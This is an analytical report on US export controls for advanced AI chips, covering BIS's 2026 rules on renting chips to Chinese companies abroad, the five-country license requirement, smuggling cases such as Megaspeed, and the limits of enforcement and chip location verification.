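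Users barred from all access included companies on the Entity List and military and military-intelligence users. The exporter had to obtain and send BIS a description of how the cloud company would screen its customers.

Further conditions applied to what customers made with rented chips. The exporter had to verify that the cloud company or its customers would not:

- transfer weights trained on the chips to anyone the license did not disclose, unless BIS agreed;
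- give a barred user remote access, directly or indirectly, to an algorithm trained on the chips.

Read literally, the condition on weights would stop a Chinese developer from publishing an open-weight model trained on rented H200s, because publishing would transfer the weights to everyone. BIS did not discuss this consequence in the rule. The condition applied only when the buyer or user rented the chips out, so a company that bought H200s for its own use could apparently publish its model without asking BIS.

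The condition on algorithms is strict too, since a model behind a public chatbot may have millions of users. A developer can refuse an account to a known military institute, but it can hardly prove that no officer uses the chatbot under another name. BIS said it would routinely check relevant parts of the certifications by any methods it considered appropriate, but most of the information would still come from companies in China that want the chips.

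The January rule left an odd set of choices for a Chinese company. In June 2026, after BIS had confirmed the headquarters test, a company in Shenzhen faced these terms:

| Way of getting computing power | License | BIS's usual policy |
|---|---|---|
| Buy H200s from the United States for a data center in Shenzhen | Required | Case by case, with remote users listed |
| Buy Blackwell chips for a data center in Shenzhen | Required | Refuse |
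| Have a Malaysian subsidiary buy either chip | Required | Refuse |
| Rent either chip from an independent Malaysian company | Not required in practice | None |

The last option, renting Blackwell chips in Malaysia, gave the company access to the strongest chips with the least scrutiny. A Blackwell chip of the kind ByteDance planned to use has about 2.5 times the TPP of an H200. BIS would have known the name of a Beijing start-up renting H200s in Shanghai, but it had no comparable list of Chinese customers renting Blackwell chips there.

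### The case for allowing rental

If the main fear is that chips will end up in Chinese military laboratories, renting them out abroad is safer than selling them to China. A cloud provider can cut off a customer the day Washington changes its policy, while a chip in a Chinese company's own building can keep working for years. Chips in Malaysia are also harder for the Chinese government to seize, and a Chinese military laboratory would presumably hesitate to send secret data to a foreign company's servers.

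How much safer renting is depends on the provider. Before November 2026, the chip rules did not require an independent Malaysian provider to tell BIS who its Chinese customers were or to disconnect a customer that BIS distrusted. The provider also had a strong financial reason not to disconnect one. If Aolani had cut off ByteDance, it could have been left with $2.5 billion of equipment and no tenant. BIS could threaten to block the provider's future purchases, but it first had to find out what was happening inside the data center. Disconnecting a customer after a training run is too late, because the customer already has the weights.

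Rental also earns money for American companies. In the ByteDance plan, much of the $2.5 billion would presumably go to Nvidia, although the rent would go to Aolani. ByteDance's engineers would also keep writing software for Nvidia's chips, which would give them less reason to help Huawei improve its own. But the revenue is easy to overstate while advanced chips are scarce, because Nvidia could probably have sold the same 36,000 chips to someone else. In January 2026, BIS refused to consider H200 sales to China that would delay American orders, but it had no such condition for Blackwell chips going to a Malaysian company with a Chinese customer.

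### The case against it

Gottheimer complained that China could evade the controls by "simply renting what they can't buy". This is accurate for training, since a company can train the same model on rented chips as on chips it owns. BIS argued in its November rule that models trained or run on rented chips could support cyber-espionage, disinformation and weapons development.

Renting chips costs more than owning them because the customer pays the provider's profit margin. It is also less secure, since the customer could lose access halfway through a training run if US policy changes, and may worry about leaving its data and unreleased models on someone else's machines. These drawbacks don't make the resulting model weaker, and ByteDance was evidently willing to accept them for a cluster that could pass the AI Diffusion Rule's threshold in about a month.

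ByteDance says it wants the chips to serve customers outside China. That is ordinary commercial work, and refusing it computing power for that purpose would mostly protect its American competitors. But a company can move the same chips from answering users' questions to training a new model, and an outsider would have trouble noticing. A promise to use 36,000 chips only to serve customers would give little assurance without monitoring.

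Whether to allow rental therefore depends mainly on its scale and on the purpose of the chip controls. If they are meant to keep Chinese companies from training the most advanced models, unrestricted rental of large clusters defeats much of that purpose. There is less reason to restrict a start-up that rents a few dozen chips, since it cannot train such a model in any reasonable time and checking every small customer would be expensive. BIS drew a similar distinction in November 2026, when it left small-scale rental out of its new license requirement.

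## The November 2026 rule on remote access and five more countries

On November 19, 2026, BIS began requiring licenses for chips that will go into foreign data centers with large Chinese customers. The rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, also added a license requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. It tightened the checks that chip factories must make and removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule from the regulations.

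This is an interim final rule, so it has bound companies since publication, although BIS can still change it after reading public comments. Data centers that already had large Chinese customers got a 90-day grace period, and some reports mistakenly gave the end of that period as the rule's start date. Morrison Foerster mentions another grace period, of 30 days, for certain shipments already on their way.

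### Chips for data centers with Chinese customers

The new § 744.24 of the EAR is an end-use control. A seller needs a license if it knows the chips will go into a data center that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from Country Group D:5 or Macau. As in the headquarters test, this means companies that are headquartered there or whose ultimate parent is.

The data center can be in any foreign country, and its owner can have any nationality. An American cloud company now needs a license to install chips in Tokyo for a large Chinese customer, just as a Japanese company does. The customers are the ones from arms-embargoed nations, although the summary printed with Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) places the data centers there.

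The control does not cover chips that never leave the United States. A Chinese company could therefore rent 5,000 H100s in Virginia without anyone needing a license for the chips, while the same contract in Tokyo would require one, even though the rule is about Chinese access to computing power.

Indirect access also counts. If the Tokyo company rents its chips to a Korean reseller, which rents them to a developer in Hangzhou, the computing power still goes to a Chinese company.

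Sellers also cannot rely on the EAR's *de minimis* rule. Normally, a foreign-made product falls outside the EAR if controlled American parts make up only a small share of its value, usually no more than 25%. But if a Japanese manufacturer sells complete data center modules, including power and cooling equipment, and American chips account for 20% of the price, § 744.24 still applies to the chips inside, according to Morrison Foerster. Few AI data centers would have qualified under the *de minimis* rule anyway, because chips usually make up much more than a quarter of their cost.

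BIS will review applications for remote access case by case, but it presumes denial if a Chinese company wants to buy a thousand Blackwell chips for its own data center in Tokyo. On paper, the company thus has a better chance of renting the same chips there. The difference makes sense if a provider can disconnect a customer when the US government asks. But case-by-case review gives applicants little idea of what BIS will accept, and BIS could refuse every application without changing the rule.

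### How many chips the threshold allows

The H100's TPP is 15,832, so the threshold in H100s is:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data center can provide Chinese companies with 757 H100s, or 94 full eight-chip servers, before § 744.24 applies. The number is lower for newer chips.

| Chip | TPP | Chips needed to exceed 12 million |
|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 2,404 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
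| Blackwell chip in ByteDance's Malaysian plan | about 40,000 | about 300 |
| GB300 processor | about 60,000 | about 200 |

The ByteDance cluster, at 1.44 billion TPP, would be 120 times the threshold. A customer renting three racks of 72 GB300 processors each would also exceed it.

An operator cannot stay below the limit just by spreading the chips over several buildings, because BIS adds up the computing power at "linked data centers". Morrison Foerster describes these as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. Suppose a Japanese company rents a Chinese developer 500 H100s in Tokyo and another 500 in Osaka:

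500 × 15,832 = 7.9 million TPP at each site

2 × 7.9 million = 15.8 million TPP together

Neither site exceeds 12 million alone. If the company has linked them, they exceed it together, and new chips for this purpose need a license. The company could avoid the license requirement by disconnecting the sites, but the developer could then no longer spread one training run across all 1,000 chips.

The outcome is harder to determine if the customer connects the sites. Two unrelated companies might each rent 500 H100s to the same Beijing developer, which writes software to train a single model across both sites. The sites would share work, but neither operator would have linked them, and the operators might not know about each other.

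It is also unclear whether operators must count small customers together. If ten Chinese start-ups each rent 100 H100s in one data center, they use 15.8 million TPP in total, but none of them comes close to the limit alone. In its introduction to the rule, BIS refers to computing power for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. The word "aggregate" in the threshold suggests adding the customers together, and a cautious operator would do so.

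### Whether 12 million TPP is the right limit

The limit looks low for BIS's stated aim of keeping Chinese companies from training advanced models. At 40% of their peak 16-bit speed, 757 H100s would need more than ten years to perform the 10^26 operations that the AI Diffusion Rule used to define an advanced model. In 90 days they could perform about 2.3 × 10^24, enough to train a model with 70 billion weights on about 5.5 trillion tokens. Such a model can be useful, but training it takes only about a fortieth of the old threshold. A Chinese carmaker that needs 1,000 H100s to run a voice assistant in Europe now faces the same requirement as a leading AI developer.

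There are two good reasons for a low limit. First, BIS is worried about companies running advanced models as well as training them, and running them, for example to support cyber-espionage, takes far fewer chips. Second, and more important, a low limit makes it harder to split an order. A Chinese company that wanted 50,000 H100s without a license would need more than 60 separate, unlinked data centers, compared with five if the limit were 10,000 H100s.

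Any TPP threshold has a weakness, which is that it measures speed and ignores time. A developer that rents 700 H100s for a year stays below the limit, while one that rents 1,500 for a week exceeds it, even though the first gets about 24 times as much computation. BIS could instead have limited each customer's total operations per year. But a seller has to decide whether it needs a license before the chips ship, when it can count them but can only guess how long a customer will use them.

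### What the seller has to know

Suppose a server maker receives an order for 2,000 H100s from a cloud company in Japan. The sale needs a license if the cloud company says it has promised 1,500 of them to a developer in Shenzhen. It doesn't need one if the cloud company has no customers yet and no plans for Chinese ones, even if the developer becomes a customer six months later.

The difficult cases are in between, such as when the cloud company already has a tenant but refuses to name it because the contract is confidential. Under the EAR's definition of knowledge, the server maker cannot protect itself by not asking, so it would be unwise for the server maker to ship without an answer if most of the cloud company's other customers are Chinese. BIS expects exporters, foreign chip factories and data centers to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including on indirect ownership.

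Even so, the standard favors sellers who learn little about their buyers' plans, because BIS has to prove what the sellers knew. Since January 2026, an exporter that wants to sell H200s to a cloud company in China has had to list the intended remote users in certain countries. BIS could have taken this stricter approach by asking every large foreign data center for a similar list.

That would have required paperwork for many sales that involved no Chinese customer, and the lists would soon have been out of date. A seller also has little control over whom a data center serves three years after delivery, so BIS left that part of the problem to the operator.

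### Customers who arrive later

BIS can regulate rental without calling it an export because the EAR treats a change of end use within a country as an in-country transfer. When a data center in Osaka starts providing more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies, its chips have a new end use. Whoever makes the transfer, such as the owner or operator, then needs a license. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even if the operator bought its servers secondhand and had no part in the original export.

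For example, a Chinese customer might start with 600 H100s, which is below the limit, and later ask for 200 more. The total would be 12.7 million TPP, so the operator would need a license before agreeing.

A takeover would be harder to deal with. Suppose a Singapore start-up rents 1,000 H100s in an Osaka data center, and a Beijing company then buys the start-up. The data center's operator might learn of the takeover from the news, but from the day it happens, the customer has a Chinese parent, and the operator would presumably need a license or have to reduce the service.

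BIS's authority to go this far is open to argument. Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains that the gap many people perceive in BIS's powers over cloud computing helped the bill pass the House. BIS can answer that it is regulating what happens to the chips, as its end-use rules for missiles and weapons have long done. That answer is good when an operator signs a new contract with a Chinese developer, but weaker in the takeover case, because the operator has neither moved the chips nor decided to use them differently.

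### Data centers that already had Chinese customers

Data centers that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days from November 19, until February 17, 2027, to obtain a license. An operator that applies promptly could still lose its biggest customer if BIS is still reviewing its application on that date.

An operator that continues without a license will "face future export restrictions", which is odd because the usual consequence of acting without a required license is a penalty. BIS may have doubted that it could punish an operator for continuing a service when nobody exports or transfers anything new. Losing access to American chips is a serious threat to a cloud company that replaces its equipment every few years, but it would matter less to a company that built one cluster for one tenant and has no plans for another.

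Applying also carries a risk. BIS maintains that chips "for" Chinese-headquartered companies already needed a license before November, and the rule contains what Morrison Foerster calls contestable assertions about earlier data centers. An applicant would have to describe the service it has been providing. If BIS then concluded that the chips had been for the Chinese tenant from the start, the application could become evidence against the company that sold them.

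The operators' best defense is BIS's advice of 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power was not subject to the EAR. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that US controls did not bar data centers from providing remote access before the new rule. BIS could reply that its advice concerned the service and that it has always controlled the delivery of the chips. That distinction is sound in principle, but a seller that delivered chips to an independent Malaysian company could reasonably have thought that the company was the buyer BIS cared about.

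The deadline seems to affect Chinese-owned data centers too. In its May 2026 guidance, BIS allowed bona fide operators to keep using chips they already had. A Shenzhen company's data center in Malaysia provides computing power to a Chinese company, its own parent, so it apparently also needs a license by February if it exceeds 12 million TPP. If so, the new rule partly reverses what BIS allowed in May.

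### The exception for recommender systems

Recommender systems select the videos, posts or products to show each user. BIS exempted commercial ones, such as those of online retailers and social media companies, because it considers them less of a threat to national security. ByteDance is likely to benefit, since recommendations are central to TikTok.

A model that ranks videos cannot design a weapon or break into a network, so the exception is reasonable if judged by the model's abilities. It fits less well with BIS's concern about "weaponized disinformation". In 2024, Congress passed a law to force a sale of TikTok's US business, partly out of fear that Beijing could influence what the app showed Americans.

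The exception is also difficult to check. Chips that rank videos during the day can train a language model at night, and the data center operator may see only that they are busy. Suppose ByteDance rented 5,000 H100s and used 4,500 for recommendations and 500 for a chatbot. If the exempt chips don't count, the remaining 500 come to 7.9 million TPP and ByteDance is below the limit. Its engineers could move 300 more chips to the chatbot in an afternoon, which would raise the total to 12.7 million.

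### The license requirement for five countries

Under the second main part of the rule, exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if the buyer has no Chinese owners or customers. A Singapore university apparently needs a license to buy a single server with eight H100s. Under the AI Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders, it could have bought about 1,700 H100s a year without a license.

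Companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States don't need a license for chips in these countries, provided that someone reports the shipments. The reports are monthly, according to Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, and Morrison Foerster explains that the exporter or other party supplying the chips must file them. This exclusion does not apply to § 744.24, so American companies still need a license to serve large Chinese customers. For an order of 1,000 H100s, the result is:

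| Data center's owner and customers | In Japan | In Malaysia |
|---|---|---|
| US company, local customers | No license | No license, but monthly reports |
| US company, one Chinese customer using all 1,000 | License | License |
| Local company, local customers | No license | License |
| Local company, one Chinese customer using all 1,000 | License | License, on two grounds |

The exclusion gives American cloud companies an advantage in all five countries. A Malaysian provider competing with Microsoft for a local bank's business must wait for a license to expand, while Microsoft doesn't. The Biden administration similarly preferred American cloud providers as gatekeepers. This preference has a security reason, because BIS can punish an American parent company far more easily than a foreign one. But that reason is hard to separate from the commercial benefit, and a government in the region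 that wants its own AI industry has little cause to accept it.

### Why these five countries

BIS describes the five countries as having "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion" in one passage and an "unacceptable" risk in another. These standards are very different, because a country's risk could easily be above normal without being unacceptable. The summary of the rule gives the same reason for all five countries. Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) lists the selection of countries among the questions the rule raises.

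Some of the choices are easy to understand. ByteDance planned clusters in Malaysia and Indonesia, and Megaspeed, which US officials suspect of helping Chinese companies get Nvidia chips, has an office in Singapore. However, ByteDance planned to rent the chips, which would leave them where the exporter had sent them. Its plans support the control on data centers with Chinese customers but provide little evidence about whether chips in Malaysia are likely to disappear. Brazil is harder to explain, since none of these cases involved it.

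BIS treats Singapore much more strictly than the United Arab Emirates. In its July 2026 rule, BIS (2026) gave the Emirati government and approved companies license-free access to advanced chips, citing the May 2025 cooperation agreement. Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica, the US-led agreement on AI supply chains, yet one of its ministries now needs a license for chips that the Emirati armed forces can buy without one. BIS may have evidence that diversion is worse through Singapore than through the Emirates. If so, publishing some of it would help the Singapore government fix the problem.

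Smugglers and their customers can also move to unlisted countries. A middleman who can no longer buy chips freely in Malaysia could try Japan or India, where most buyers still need no license. To counter this, the rule lets the commerce secretary add countries after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security advisor. The government can respond quickly, but companies planning a data center in an unlisted country have to consider that the country might be added during construction.

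BIS also threatened countries that tolerate evasion of the rule. The possible consequences include:

- restrictions on their exports to the United States;
- new license requirements for advanced chips;
- a worse position in the EAR's country groups;
- Entity List designations and temporary export bans for the people and companies involved.

The first of these would affect industries unrelated to AI. The AI Diffusion Rule had offered governments a larger quota in return for security assurances. The summary of the new rule lists penalties for governments that tolerate evasion but no comparable reward for those that prevent it. Governments with little control over their cloud companies may find that unfair. The threat could still work, because even a small chance of losing access to the American market is a strong reason to inspect a few data centers.

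### Chip factories and their customers

The rule also concerns the January 2025 presumption that an advanced chip belongs in 3A090.a unless the factory making it can show otherwise. The factory can do so if, for example, a BIS-approved packaging company confirms that the finished chip has fewer than 30 billion transistors (an H100 has 80 billion).

BIS has given designers fewer ways to overcome the presumption if they are in places where AI chips require a license. According to Morrison Foerster, the location of the designer's headquarters can matter, and so can that of its ultimate parent. BIS wants to oversee companies that use factories in third countries to get chips they could not otherwise buy.

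The change works together with the license requirement for the five countries. Before November, the presumption apparently did not stop TSMC from delivering a Singapore designer's chip to Singapore, because deliveries there required no license. They now require one, so a Chinese-controlled shell company in Singapore would have trouble getting AI chips made this way even if it hid its owners.

The same rules apply to honest designers. A Singapore company that makes processors for phones or cars may have to go through additional checks, or apply for a license, to receive its own products. A shell company in Japan would face fewer obstacles, because only the headquarters test would apply to it.

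### The end of the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule in the November rule, as it had promised in May 2025. BIS deleted the worldwide license requirement, several license exceptions and entry 4E091, which covered model weights.

BIS had never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so deleting it changes little for most sellers. But they no longer have to check the regulations against an announcement to know which parts to ignore. This should prevent a repeat of the dispute over sales to Chinese subsidiaries.

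Deleting 4E091 leaves the control list stricter on chips than on model weights, which is odd because weights are easier to copy and harder to recover. An American developer can send the weights of its strongest closed model to a company in Malaysia without a license under the list, while the Malaysian company needs one for a server to run the model on. The government can still restrict weights through end-use rules or by writing to a particular developer, but it has to know about the transfer or the model in advance.

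Morrison Foerster points out that BIS kept two parts of the Diffusion Rule. One is the worldwide scope of the foreign direct product rule for advanced chips. Without it, much of the trade between Taiwan and Southeast Asia would fall outside BIS's jurisdiction. The other is the Advanced Compute Manufacturing exception, which lets companies send controlled chips to certain factories for production work. Malaysia has a large chip-packaging industry, so the new license requirement would be much more disruptive without this exception.

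### Who wrote the rule, and how it can still change

BIS (2026) disclosed in its press release that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had ordered and drafted the rule. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, who responded, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS". The authorship matters because companies take their questions about export rules to BIS, whose staff will have to interpret terms such as "linked data centers" that officials outside BIS chose.

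Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal involving Jensen Huang. According to Stan, Huang had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive the week before, after admitting a relationship with a former Megaspeed executive. The scandal may have affected the timing, but Congress had been pressing for action on remote access long before, and lawyers at Wiley described the rule as long-awaited.

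John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule. He said in the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) that America's most advanced chips are "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy". But the rule still lets a Chinese company rent Blackwell chips abroad without a license below the threshold, and BIS will consider each application above it.

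Morrison Foerster found that industry had generally expected some parts of the rule but not others, and it names the threshold and the method of adding up linked sites as key subjects for comments. Comments matter more for this rule than for most regulations because the Export Control Reform Act exempts BIS from much of the judicial review that other agencies face. BIS is accepting comments until January 19, 2027, four weeks before the deadline for existing data centers. Any resulting changes will probably come too late for operators that have to obtain a license by that deadline.

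## Chip smuggling and the capacity to enforce the rules

The chip rules only work if sellers and buyers tell the truth about who is buying the chips and where they will go. Smugglers lie about one or both to get chips to China without a license. Renting chips abroad, which was lawful until November 2026, was not smuggling, and neither were sales to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries that the sellers believed were legal.

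On November 16, 2026, the US Commerce and Justice Departments announced that prosecutors had charged 17 people in six smuggling investigations since President Trump returned to office. The alleged smuggling involved semiconductors worth billions of dollars, according to Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026).

### Cases in Texas, Florida and California

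The clearest case is in Houston, because two of the defendants, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in October 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities, according to MLex's *US authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network* (2025). The case involved at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, or very roughly 4,000 to 5,000 chips at $30,000 to $40,000 each. The Justice Department seized $50 million in Nvidia products and cash.

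Two other men were in custody when the department announced the case that December. A criminal complaint alleges that one of them worked with others to get chips through intermediaries and "straw purchasers", people who buy in their own name for someone else. They allegedly claimed that the chips were for American customers or for places that needed no license, such as Taiwan and Thailand (California Insider's *2 Chinese Nationals Detained Over Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia AI Chips*). Hsu's guilty plea does not prove these allegations.

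Axios (2025) reported that the announcement coincided with Trump's decision to allow H200 sales to China in return for 25% of the revenue. Prosecutors were calling the chips a threat to national security while the president was allowing their sale, although exporting an H200 without a license was still a crime.

Prosecutors in Florida indicted two US citizens and two Chinese nationals in November 2025 over a scheme that the Department of Justice alleges ran from September 2023 to November 2025. According to investingLive (2025), the group sent 400 A100s to China through Malaysia, using a front company in Tampa and false paperwork, and received nearly $4 million in wire transfers from China. Authorities intercepted further shipments that were to go through Thailand, made up of ten HP supercomputers with H100s and 50 separate H200s.

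The A100 is an older chip, so the shipments that got through contained less computing power than the number suggests:

400 × 4,992 = 2.0 million TPP, or about 126 H100s

If each HP machine held eight H100s, as servers of this kind usually do, the intercepted shipments contained 130 chips with the same score as the H100. Authorities would then have stopped about half of the chips the group tried to send.

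Federal agents also arrested two Chinese nationals in California in August 2025 for allegedly using a company in El Monte to export tens of millions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, including H100s, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Charges Chinese Nationals With Nvidia Chips Export Breach* (2025). In March 2026, the Justice Department charged three people with illegally diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers and AI technology to China, according to Sputnik (2026), a Russian state outlet summarizing an NBC report.

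These four cases appear to account for 12 of the 17 people charged.

### The Megaspeed investigation

Megaspeed, the Singapore data center company suspected of renting chips to Chinese customers, is also under investigation for possibly letting chips leave the region. The inquiry is the largest known by the value of the company's purchases, but US authorities had not announced charges against Megaspeed by late November 2026.

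The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025, its investigators asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and the next month Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. The Justice Department has since taken over the criminal investigation.

Singapore's police and customs began their own investigation in February 2025 because they suspected that Megaspeed and other companies had made false declarations when buying servers. The servers passed through Singapore to Malaysia, and police wanted to know whether they had then gone elsewhere, according to the Ministry of Home Affairs' *Singapore's Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026). In February 2026, the police concluded that they did not have enough evidence of offenses by Megaspeed's former chief executive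 in connection with the declarations. They are still investigating the company and six other people, none of whom has been in Singapore since the inquiry began.

Megaspeed says it has cooperated with US inspections and takes export control law seriously. It has hired an American law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips, according to CNA's *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections* (2026).

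Press reports differ on how much the company bought. Evertiq cites earlier reporting of more than $4.8 billion in Nvidia chips over two years, while Johnson mentions reports of $12 billion in deals, which may include orders that Nvidia never filled. At the cost of about $70,000 per chip in ByteDance's Malaysian plan, $4.8 billion would buy almost 70,000 chips. None of these figures shows how many chips went to China, if any did.

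On November 23, 2026, BIS put Megaspeed and six other companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand on the Entity List. The rule cites only a "significant risk" that the companies are or will become involved in diversion, according to a Bot Mutiny blog post that quotes it, *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026). That is a lower standard than a criminal court would apply. Some news reports nonetheless describe the listing as a response to chips that Megaspeed had diverted.

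Because advanced chips had already needed a license in all three countries since November 19, the listing mostly affects other goods and purchases in other countries. The seven companies now need a license for everything covered by the EAR, wherever they buy it, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. BIS had to name each company because the Affiliates Rule was still suspended.

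The listing also came 17 months after Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. In that time, a server reseller that checked the Entity List would have found no warning about the company. BIS may have waited to avoid disturbing the criminal investigation, but the delay meant that only sellers with inside knowledge could act on the government's suspicions.

### How many chips have reached China

Grunewald and Fist (2025), in a report for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips to China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because nobody has a reliable count, so researchers have to infer the total from scattered evidence, such as court records, news reports and resellers' offers.

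The American prosecutions provide a rough check. The March 2026 charges and the Houston, Florida and California cases add up to about $2.7 billion. At prices between $30,000 and $70,000 per chip, including the server, that would be:

$2.7 billion ÷ $70,000 ≈ 39,000 chips

$2.7 billion ÷ $30,000 = 90,000 chips

This total includes shipments that authorities intercepted, and most of it is based on allegations. But it leaves out chips moved by smugglers whom investigators have not found. Tens of thousands of chips have therefore probably reached China illegally, and the true number could be several times higher.

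The lower figure is slightly more than the 36,000 chips in ByteDance's Malaysian plan. So one rental contract could have given a Chinese company about as much computing power as all the smuggling in these four cases, apparently without breaking US law. Smuggled chips still matter because they are more attractive for military work than chips that a foreign provider controls.

Nvidia's statements about chip diversion are in dispute. In June 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the company's general counsel and audit committee chair to explain them, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Warren Probes NVIDIA's Compliance With Export Control Laws and Regulations* (2026). Warren said recent smuggling cases raised "serious questions" about Nvidia's compliance practices. Nvidia has an interest in a low estimate of diversion, since a high one would strengthen the case for tighter controls on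 its products.

### BIS's staff, money and penalties

BIS had a budget of about $191 million in fiscal year 2025. This paid for writing the rules, deciding on licenses and enforcing controls on everything from aircraft parts to chemicals. The budget was about 4% of what Megaspeed reportedly spent on Nvidia chips.

The agency had around a dozen export control officers stationed abroad. Their work includes *end-use checks*, which are visits to foreign buyers to see whether they are genuine and still have the goods. Twelve officers each visiting two companies a week for 50 weeks would complete 1,200 checks a year, and these would have to cover every kind of controlled product. Other US officials can also make checks, but the total is on the order of a thousand a year.

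No public register lists the foreign data centers that hold controlled chips, so it is hard to say what share of them BIS could visit. The number of places to watch is probably large. A data center exceeds the November 2026 rule's threshold with 95 eight-chip H100 servers, which could fit in one rented hall of a building with many tenants, and smugglers' customers need even less space.

Until recently, BIS staff manually compared the foreign parties in license applications with intelligence records. The agency now has a system that automatically screens the foreign companies in every application (WorldECR, 2025). This only helps if buyers apply, and independent buyers in Malaysia, for example, did not have to in practice until November 2026. The system should now screen honest buyers there, as well as fronts that have to apply under their own names.

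Penalties are BIS's other main tool. Fortune (2026) reported that in the year to May 2026, BIS announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor technology sent illegally to China. But more than four-fifths of that apparently came from two large American companies that do not sell AI chips. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, received a $252 million penalty, and Cadence, which makes chip design software, agreed to pay $95 million.

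The Applied Materials penalty was exactly twice the value of the $126 million in equipment that the company had shipped, which is the civil maximum for a case of that size. A fine like this can deter an established company, but it may not deter a reseller that makes a 20% profit on smuggled chips:

chance of a fine × 200% of the sale = 20% of the sale

chance of a fine = 10%

If BIS catches fewer than one sale in ten, the reseller profits on average even if it pays every fine in full. A front company with an empty bank account won't pay at all. Prison is therefore the more serious threat, but prosecutors have to prove that the smuggler acted willfully, and the smuggler has to be somewhere they can make an arrest.

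### What an inspector can find out

An inspection answers some questions much better than others.

| Question | Useful evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the chip? | Serial numbers, compared with the seller's records | The owner can move the chip after the visit |
| Who owns the company that has it? | Company registers, bank records, contracts | A front can hide the real owner |
| Who is using it remotely? | Customer accounts, payments, network logs | A customer can rent on behalf of someone else |

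An inspector doesn't have to look at every server to find a large theft. Suppose a company bought 1,000 servers and secretly sent 100 of them to China. An inspector picks 20 serial numbers at random from the purchase records and asks to see those machines. The chance that all 20 are still there is:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 12%

With 50 serial numbers, the chance falls below 1%. But if only ten servers are missing, a check of 50 would miss the theft about 60% of the time. These odds also assume that the inspector has the seller's records and can choose the machines, so they don't hold if the company chooses which room to show.

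Advance notice can also undermine an inspection, because a company that expects a visit can borrow servers for the day or move suspicious ones elsewhere. If a server is moved a week after the visit, the inspector will find out only by returning.

Ownership and remote use are harder to verify because the evidence is in documents and computer records, much of it kept outside the building. A Shenzhen company could control a data center through a loan or private agreement that appears in no public register. To check remote use, an inspector would need the operator's customer records and a way to confirm that the customer wasn't reselling its access. Physical inspection therefore detects smuggling well but does much less to enforce the November 2026 limits on renting chips to Chinese companies, under which a seller's liability depends on what it knew about its customers.

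BIS officers and local law enforcement officials inspected Megaspeed on June 24, 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). The inspection was voluntary, so Megaspeed could have refused it. Singapore's account does not include the results. The company has now hired lawyers to count its chips, which suggests that the inspection did not establish where all the chips were.

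### Checking a chip's location from a distance

A chip could instead report its own location. The most discussed method relies on the fact that no signal can travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond. A trusted server sends the chip a message and measures how long the answer takes:

maximum distance = 300 km × response time in milliseconds ÷ 2

The calculation divides by two because the signal travels both ways. If a chip in southern Malaysia answers a server in Singapore within 4 milliseconds, it is at most 600 kilometers away. Even Hainan, China's southernmost province, is nearly 2,000 kilometers from Singapore, so the chip can't be in China.

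A slow reply reveals much less about where a chip is. A reply after 25 milliseconds would show only that the chip is within 3,750 kilometers of the server. The chip might be in China, or it might be in Malaysia on a congested network. The method therefore needs trusted servers near the data centers, and it gives a maximum distance rather than an exact location.

Relaying the messages through Malaysia would not help a smuggler, because a relay adds time. The smuggler might instead try to have another device answer for the chip. To prevent this, each chip needs a secret cryptographic key that nobody can copy, which it uses to sign its answers. Even then, a smuggler could keep a stolen chip off the internet. The authorities would notice that the chip had stopped responding, but by then it might already be in China.

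Location checks also don't identify who is renting the chip. If ByteDance rented a chip in Malaysia, the check would correctly show that the chip was in Malaysia.

### The Chip Security Act

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025 to require some form of location verification. According to investingLive, the Florida indictment in November 2025 added to the pressure for the bill.

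The version of the Chip Security Act that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism", but this need not be remote tracking. The Commerce Department would choose among permitted mechanisms that include remote location checks and periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site, according to Rehman (2026) in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post about the bill's text. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) also lists statements by the companies themselves among the options.

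Commerce would have up to one year to impose the requirement, using techniques that were feasible when the bill became law. Rehman objects that this is too slow and that "periodic" inspections could be predictable. The second objection is stronger because a smuggler who knew the schedule could plan around it. Commerce could fix this by making the inspections random, which the bill seems to allow.

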